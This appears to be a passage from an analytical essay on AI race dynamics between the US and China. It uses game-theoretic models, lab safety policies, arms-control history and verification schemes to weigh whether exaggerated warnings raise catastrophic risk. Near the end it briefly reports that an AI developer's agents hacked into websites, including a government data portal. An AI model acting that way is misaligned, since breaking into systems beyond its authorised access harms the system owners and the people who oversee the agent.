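The formula for the public case follows from what the second team would gain by overtaking. Suppose the leader has a lead of *d* and a safety level of *s*. To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is the chance that its AI works. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is worth 1 − *e* to the second team, so the second team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when *s* − *d* equals *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *d*/*e*.

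With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If an inflated warning convinces the leader that its lead is only 0.2, it cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent. The leader gains nothing from the cut, because the rival was too far behind to overtake it even by taking no precautions.

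Armstrong and colleagues don't model mistaken beliefs, so this example extends their paper. The same extension shows what could happen if the leader misses a threat. If its real lead is 0.2 but it believes it has 0.6, it will choose a safety level of 0.6. A rival that notices can win with a safety level just under 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster about 60 per cent. A rival that doesn't notice and takes no precautions will also win, and disaster is then certain. A well-informed leader would have won, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Complacency therefore makes the leader lose the race and can make disaster more or less likely, while a false alarm only makes it more likely.

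A warning can also raise enmity. A team with a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.6 takes full precautions. If it comes to believe that a Chinese victory would mean permanent domination, its enmity may rise to 1, which would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 40 per cent. This could happen even if everyone had measured the lag correctly.

### Models that qualify the result

#### How much a small lead matters

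In the Oxford model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They define *k* as a country's capability minus its safety level, and country 1 wins with probability exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)). The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how surely a lead in *k* brings victory. A country whose *k* is 0.4 higher than its rival's wins about 60 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 98 per cent when *m* is 10.

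When countries learn how capable their rivals are, they compete less if they find that they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply if they find that they are nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. They expect races to be decisive when a new technology improves on an existing one, and luck to matter more when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. AI could fit either description. Companies have made great progress by scaling up known methods, but some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that those methods will lead to AGI.

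They also cite earlier research in which a state that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, which makes the race riskier than it would be if everyone knew the truth. Accurate information can be dangerous in a close race, but exaggerating a rival's progress can also add risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another strategic model, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, examines how the weaker side behaves. It finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But when enmity is high, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous. So a long American lead may not be reassuring if China is desperate enough to take the risk.

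#### Whether the prize outweighs the danger

Abraham and colleagues at RAND model two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a steady pace and accelerating, which means giving less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. A country that stays steady while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first.

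Accelerating brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates regardless of what it expects the other to do, although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is less than *c*, they are in a coordination game, and each wants to do what the other does.

Warnings about a rival's plans matter most in the coordination game. Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 40, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 20, so the gain from accelerating is 12. A government should accelerate only if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to do so (1 − 12/20). If its honest estimate is 25 per cent, it should stay steady, but an inflated estimate of 60 per cent would make it accelerate. If the rival was in fact staying steady, this mistake loses the country 8 points and the rival 32. The opposite mistake, staying steady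 while the rival accelerates, loses the country 12.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a warning about the rival's plans doesn't change the country's decision, because it was going to accelerate anyway. But a warning about the prize can create the dilemma. If officials come to think the difference between first and second place is 110 rather than 60, the gain from accelerating rises to 22, more than the cost of 20.

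Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds, with AGI arriving at an unpredictable time. In this version, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development brings greater benefits in the meantime. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper by Root (2026), adds catastrophic risks that accumulate over time, which could also make cooperation more attractive.

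A large danger doesn't always restrain people, though. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. If coming second seems infinitely bad, it becomes rational to dismantle safety rules to go faster.

#### Whether winning alone is worth it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premise of a decisive military advantage, and assume that governments are rational and put their own survival first. But a system strong enough to defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control. They conclude that the two governments are in a "trust dilemma", in which both would rather hold back together than race, and each would race only if it expected the other to.

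If their illustrative payoffs are read in the order their argument requires, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back unless it is at least 89 per cent sure that its rival will race, so even a badly inflated warning might not change its decision.

Another example in the same paper is much more sensitive to estimates of what a rival will do. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't, which would be just as bad as losing control. America therefore builds it. If the real chance that China would go ahead were 5 per cent, holding back would have been the better choice, and the inflated estimate would have caused the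 race. The argument for restraint depends on what governments think of each other and on how dangerous they think superintelligence is, since a government confident that it could control the technology might prefer to win alone.

#### Whether rivals can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop for good. The risk of disaster grows as the more advanced firm's technology improves. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each would prefer to stop if the other did.

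If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither continues past a definite point. If they find out slowly, they may race until disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' result seems to contradict this because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. When firms can respond, openness gives each one a reason to stop, because it knows the other will see. Using a related model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their capabilities until they release a product.

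Trust also matters in *Racing to Ruin*, where it means believing that a rival is rational rather than a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. In this model, a warning that portrays China's leaders as bent on domination at any cost could do harm even if its estimate of the lag were correct. But if a rival really will never stop, trusting it won't prevent the disaster either.

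### How well the assumptions fit AI

Most of these models have a single winner. In practice, Chinese AI systems have followed American ones within months, and *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* notes that a follower might benefit from the leader's work. If second place is worth having, developers have less reason to take risks to finish first. But when several developers finish, any of them could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's choices affect safety. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

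The single-winner models also don't specify who the second team is. In the Oxford model, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the team directly behind it. For a leading American AI company, that is usually another American company. If the company is watching its nearest competitor, a warning about a Chinese one several months further back shouldn't make it less careful. The warning might have that effect if the company's leaders would mind losing to China much more than losing to another American company. The Oxford model can't represent that, because every team in it has the same enmity towards every other.

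There are also good reasons to doubt that a developer must lose a unit of safety for each unit of speed. In early 2025 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, urged its AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI, which makes a company faster without cancelling any tests. Carelessness may also slow a company down, because, as Abraham and colleagues point out, small accidents could cause a public backlash and stall development. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves fewer months to study the systems at each level of capability, and draws people and computing power away from safety research. A company could therefore keep all its tests and still understand its models less well.

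The models of international races also treat each state as one decision maker, and Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that countries guide their companies' choices. Yet the American government hasn't always acted as if it were determined to win. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. According to Rendall and colleagues, this meant losing most of the government's AI staff, including people working on safety. The loss weakened the government's ability to race at all, as well as to race carefully. A warning that reaches the president may therefore have little effect on a laboratory's test schedule, while a chief executive convinced by the warning can change the schedule without consulting anyone.

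### What developers have done

The Manhattan Project offers mixed evidence. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that uncertainty about Germany's progress helped put speed ahead of safety. Albert Einstein, who had encouraged the American effort, said in 1947 that he wouldn't have helped if he had known the Germans would fail. But when the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the scientists calculated that this was very unlikely. *The Manhattan Trap* recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said that accepting Nazi rule would have been better than risking the end of humanity.

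AI companies began addressing rivals in their safety policies before warnings about Chinese AI became as strong as they are now. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe seemed imminent.

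In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Under the new policy it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). As in the Oxford formula, a developer can be more cautious when its lead is longer. Anthropic's willingness to pause now depends partly on its estimate of that lead, so an exaggerated report of a rival's progress could persuade it not to pause. A reasonable defence of the policy is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful companies will soon have the most advanced models, and the pause may not have made anyone safer.

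OpenAI adopted a similar condition in its updated Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, tell the public, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These checks make it harder to use a rumour about a rival as an excuse, although OpenAI would carry them out itself. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had said that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

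Developers have also added precautions when a rival seemed close. In May 2025, four months after DeepSeek's R1 unsettled the markets, Anthropic applied stricter security and misuse protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them. In July, as a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and added safeguards. Both companies had good reason to feel competitive pressure at the time. These measures probably delayed them much less than a pause in development would have, so they may show only that companies keep precautions that don't delay them much.

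The heads of two leading laboratories have said that their competitors affect whether they would slow down. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take these remarks as the starting point for *Racing to Ruin*. Hassabis and Amodei may have been sincere, but their position is also convenient for a company that would like to continue.

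None of these statements or policies shows that fear of China was the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI referred to competitors or other developers in general, and most of their closest competitors are American. Several prominent safety researchers who left leading laboratories in 2024 complained that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. To trace a dropped precaution to a warning about China, researchers would need records that companies seldom publish, showing what tests the company planned, what it believed about its Chinese rivals, and whether it shortened the tests after that belief changed.

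## Whether warnings make agreements to slow AI harder

A laboratory head who would pause only if every competitor paused needs an agreement, and covering Chinese competitors would require one between Washington and Beijing. Warnings about Chinese AI can make such an agreement harder to reach, because they make it politically riskier to propose and lead governments to demand more inspection than a rival is likely to allow. But Washington and Beijing began a new round of talks on AI in September 2026, during some of the loudest warnings so far.

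By late November the talks had produced a plan for a hotline and a spoken understanding about military AI, but no limit on the pace of AI development. It's hard to say how much the warnings contributed to this modest result, because compliance with an agreement to slow AI would be hard to verify even if the two governments trusted each other much more.

### How a warning gets in the way

If the United States stopped for six months and China didn't, the pause would use up most or all of a lead of four to eight months. The smaller the reported lead, the more a pause looks like surrender. But this argument applies only to stopping alone. If both countries stop and keep their word, the lead stays the same, whatever its size.

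The size of China's lag matters to a joint pause because one side might cheat. Suppose both countries agree to stop, but China secretly continues at its old pace and gains a month on America every month. Suppose also that American companies need one month to restart once they find out. If the real lag is seven months, inspectors can take up to six months to discover the cheating without America falling behind. If officials believe an inflated warning that the lag is three months, they will insist on inspections that can detect cheating within two. That is three times as fast as they need, and they may reject an agreement that would have protected them.

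Officials could also overestimate China's lag. If the real lag is three months and they believe it is seven, they may accept inspections that take six months. By the time American companies have restarted, China could be four months ahead. This assumes China could keep up its pace without new American models to learn from, which it might not manage if distillation matters as much as the American agencies allege.

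Cold War estimators tended to ignore the harm of losing an agreement. Garthoff describes how they favoured the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only buy too much insurance. Between 1946 and 1952, one series of estimates repeatedly put the Soviet capacity to attack eighteen months to two years in the future, so the date kept receding. A government that always expects its greatest danger to come soon will rarely think the time is right to accept limits.

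#### Attacks on people who want to talk

At a 2026 panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists, Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent posted that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

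A senator with a safe seat and a long record of unpopular positions can put up with such attacks, but a junior official who wants to be confirmed for a better job may decide not to organise the next panel. The attacks on Sanders don't prove that anyone has made that decision, and it would be hard to find out because people seldom disclose that they decided against holding a meeting.

At about the time of Bessent's post, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official discussions on AI, with Bessent leading the American side, and by September he was doing so. Politicians with a reputation for toughness can sometimes negotiate where others can't, because it is harder to call them naive. Richard Nixon, who had made his name as an anti-communist, signed the first limits on Soviet and American long-range missiles in 1972. So the attacks may have less effect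 on whether talks happen than on which politicians can safely hold them.

#### Advocates of restraint in China

The United States' AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opened with the statement that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant in a meeting at the World AI Conference in Shanghai around the same time said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

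The mechanism is plausible. A Chinese official who wants stricter rules has to persuade colleagues who worry about falling behind, and those colleagues can now quote the American government saying it intends to dominate. American lobbyists make the same argument against regulation by pointing to China.

This evidence, though, is one remark by an unnamed person, which an American visitor passed on to a reporter. Someone who favours guardrails also has a reason to tell Americans that their language is doing damage. And the remark is about America declaring what it wants, whereas a warning is about what China has or intends. An American president could announce that he means to dominate AI without exaggerating China's progress.

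Chinese work on AI safety continued after the plan appeared. Mint reports that China's internet regulator updated its safety framework in September 2026, noting that AI was becoming more able to act on people's behalf and to deceive them. The people arguing for guardrails might have got stronger rules if America had used different language, but they had not lost the argument altogether.

#### What the public thinks

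Warnings could also make voters less willing to slow AI down, but the evidence for this is thin. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Respondents read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a nationalist argument for staying ahead, some read that the race could lead to war, and some read an appeal to common humanity. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

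The nationalist argument had little effect on people's answers, but the warning about war had more and made people less keen on military investment. Many respondents also saw no conflict between spending more on military AI and cooperating with China, so voters may agree with a politician who wants both.

This doesn't settle the question. Even the comparison group had read that a race was beginning, so the experiment could compare arguments about a race but couldn't measure the effect of the race story itself. Its questions were also about military spending, and it was run years before ChatGPT, when few people had any reason to think about a pause. A more direct test would tell only some respondents that China is a few months behind and then ask everyone whether the government should slow AI development or regulate it. It isn't clear that anyone has run one.

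### Why a close rival can make a deal easier

The governments that negotiated the 1972 limits had spent years alarmed about each other's missiles. In January 1964, when America was far ahead, President Lyndon Johnson proposed that both countries freeze their long-range nuclear forces. The Soviets refused. They had about 200 ICBM launchers, and a freeze would have kept them permanently behind. Formal talks began in November 1969, when the Soviets had nearly caught up with the Americans or, by some counts, overtaken them.

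China is now in something like the Soviet position of 1964. Mint found that people at leading Chinese laboratories thought they were at least months behind and were unwilling to slow down while America improved its systems. Some said that an existential threat seemed remote. Qian told the newspaper that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. If she is right, Chinese developers might take the danger more seriously as they get closer to the frontier. Beijing would also have more to lose from a race once it was no longer behind.

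A true warning that China is nearly level would then be a reason to negotiate. But a narrow gap, which makes the follower more willing to negotiate, can make the leader less willing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions on AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A president who believed that China was about to overtake the US might feel much less free to approve them.

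In 1972 each country could feel that it was ahead in something. The Soviet Union had more launchers, and America had better submarines and a lead in putting several warheads on one missile. AI might eventually allow a similar trade, with America ahead in chips and models and China ahead in electricity and factories. But nobody has yet proposed a deal in which those advantages would offset one another, and it is hard to see how extra electricity would make up for a worse model.

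### What satellites could see, and what they can't see in AI

The satellites that ended the missile gap also made arms limits possible, because they could show whether a rival was keeping its word as well as whether a threat was exaggerated. The 1972 interim agreement froze the number of fixed ICBM launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and a little over 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Each side would check the other using what the agreement called national technical means, mostly satellites. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

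The negotiators limited launchers partly because they could count them. A silo takes many months to dig, stays in one place and has one obvious use. Satellite images could not show how many warheads each missile carried. In 1970 the Americans had proposed banning multiple warheads, with on-site inspections, but the Soviets refused the inspections. The 1972 agreement therefore did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and both countries went on to add thousands of warheads.

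The test ban of 1963 had followed the same pattern. It prohibited nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It allowed tests underground, where small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes, because the two sides couldn't agree on the number of inspections.

With AI, the easily visible parts are even less informative. Satellite images can show a large data centre, its power lines and its cooling equipment, but not whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model, answering customers' questions or designing cars. A better algorithm leaves no trace until someone uses it or talks about it. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI capabilities are often imprecise or wrong, so even inspectors with full access to a model might disagree about whether it was over the limit.

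| What an agreement could limit | What an outsider can observe | How a country could get round the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Satellites can count them | Put more warheads on each missile |
| Large data centres | Size, power supply and cooling | Claim that they only serve customers, or rent computers abroad |
| Advanced chips | Factory output and sales, with the makers' help | Smuggle chips, or stockpile them before the agreement |
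| Algorithms | Very little, unless researchers publish | Keep them on private computers |
| Finished models | Test results, once a company releases the model | Leave the model unreleased |

Chips are probably the best thing to count. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and training a leading model takes many of them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to check how people use these chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would collect snapshots from some of the chips and check that each came from a run the developer had declared. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a secret stock.

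Inspectors wouldn't need to visit every chip. If a fraction *f* of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors checked *n* chips at random, they would have a chance of 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* of finding at least one of them. If the run used 1 per cent of the chips, checking 300 would catch it about 95 per cent of the time, assuming that no one could fake the snapshots and that the inspectors knew about all the chips. Both are large assumptions. Smuggled chips would not be in the sample, and American officials already have trouble tracing chips that reach China against their wishes.

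A limit on computing power would also weaken with time. Suppose researchers halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability every year. After three years, a training run at the original limit would match one that used eight times as much computing at the start. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit and negotiate each reduction.

AI might help verify agreements to slow AI. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms agreements and perhaps let countries make commitments they can't go back on. But an agreement to slow down before AGI exists would have to work without it.

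### How much inspection a government can bear

Arming is expensive, so two rivals could usually both save money by each having fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that governments seldom agree to such limits mainly because each side needs to check that the other is complying. Inspections must be open enough to prove compliance, but if they are too open, they give away information that makes the inspected country easier to attack or overtake. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can prove compliance without giving away that information, and often there isn't one.

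They find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. Saddam Hussein had an incentive to obstruct weapons inspectors even when he had little left to hide, because people who could search his palaces might also help his enemies find him. Khrushchev had a similar worry, and wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He was right, since he had only four ICBMs in 1961. His secrecy protected his bluff, but it also sustained the American fears that made an agreement so difficult.

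Satellites eased the trade-off because neither country had to let inspectors in. Satellite images showed roughly where the silos were, but knowing a silo's position wasn't enough to destroy it in the 1960s, so both countries could tolerate the exposure. Both also had missiles on submarines, which the satellites couldn't track.

The exposure could be much worse in AI. To confirm that a laboratory isn't running a forbidden experiment, an inspector might want to read its code, which is what a rival would most like to have. If someone could explain the key ideas in an hour's phone call, as Aschenbrenner says, a single dishonest inspector could do more damage than a year of hacking. A country still has all its missiles after an inspector visits a silo, but a laboratory that lost its secrets might also lose its lead.

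AI has two features that, according to Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), make a technology especially hard to limit. Its military and civilian versions look alike, so inspectors need to look closely. It is also used throughout the armed forces and the economy, so close inspection exposes a great deal else.

Warnings that a rival is close behind make the trade-off harder. A government that believes its rival is two months behind needs faster and more thorough inspection of that rival before it can accept an agreement, for the reason in the earlier example. It can also allow less inspection at home, because a rival that close could use a stolen idea almost at once. This caution is justified if the warning is accurate, but an inflated warning can rule out an agreement that both countries could safely have signed.

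By autumn 2026, American agencies were accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, and China's security minister was warning about leaks. Neither government was likely to let the other's engineers into its best laboratories.

Shavit's method is partly an attempt to avoid this problem, since a snapshot and a training record can show what kind of run took place without opening the whole laboratory. Whether it would still reveal too much is a technical question that engineers could make progress on before any treaty exists, and both governments could fund the work without trusting each other.

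### The proposals and talks of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

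In the same essay, Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world, and wrote that America should keep restricting chip exports and taking other steps to slow China down, according to Mint. Offering to slow down together is consistent with these restrictions if a comfortable lead gives America room to be careful. But the offer looks less generous to a reader in Beijing when it comes with a plan to keep China behind.

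Two days later a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called American appeals to slow AI "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. On the same day Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. The essay had urged both countries to slow down, but each government used its rival as a reason to carry on.

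That is good evidence that suspicion shapes how governments receive these proposals, but weaker evidence that the warning in Amodei's essay made an agreement harder to reach. Trump had opposed limits on AI since his first day back in office, and Beijing might well have rejected even an essay that didn't mention China.

#### From September to November

The talks went ahead anyway. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led a dialogue on AI in September, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. The two governments had already held one in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, but this was the first within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

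The American and Chinese statements about the talks were nearly identical. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and promises another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called them an AI dialogue and said the next exchange would be "in November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither mentioned slowing AI development.

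The next day Trump said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he had also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The race was thus his stated reason for refusing limits, but he was insisting at the time that America was well ahead, so fear of a narrow gap can't have been the whole explanation.

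Bessent described the aims of the dialogue in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare good ways to test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control.

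On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. He evidently saw no conflict between the warning and the agreement.

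The agreement is vague. It appears in no written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese foreign ministry's account names no military limits, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes, and the American government hasn't said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. President Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is harder to define because it covers far more than nuclear weapons.

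The hotline may turn out to be more useful. OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, and how either government would convince the other that it hadn't ordered an attack. A hotline for such cases doesn't require inspections or reveal algorithms, so it avoids the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. But the investor Stephen Wu told AFP that its value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. The two governments had published neither detail, according to The Straits Times.

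These results fit the argument that warnings do harm, because the two governments agreed only on things that leave each free to race. Abiri predicts a similar outcome, arguing that the logic of an arms race reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". The results also fit the opposing argument, since heavy warnings didn't stop the talks from starting. And they are roughly what one would expect from two rivals that have held few official talks about a technology neither knows how to inspect. Chan thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and he might have said so even if nobody had described AI development as a race.

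Opinions in the American debate can change quickly. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI and one of the best-known advocates of the AI race, bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". On 22 November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay warning that people might not keep control of a superintelligence. The essay did not call for a treaty with China, but VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

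United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next session of the dialogue for 27 November. It isn't clear whether the session took place. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and that their trade truce ran until 10 January 2027. Because the AI talks are part of the trade consultations, a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt them for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

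Abiri suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November that the two governments' talks turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent had said he expected, and it would require much less inspection than a pause. Each government could enforce the rules on its own companies and show the other the test results without handing over any code. If both required the same three weeks of testing, neither would gain on the other. But such rules would not cover models that companies build and never release, and each government would still rely largely on the other's word that the tests had taken place.
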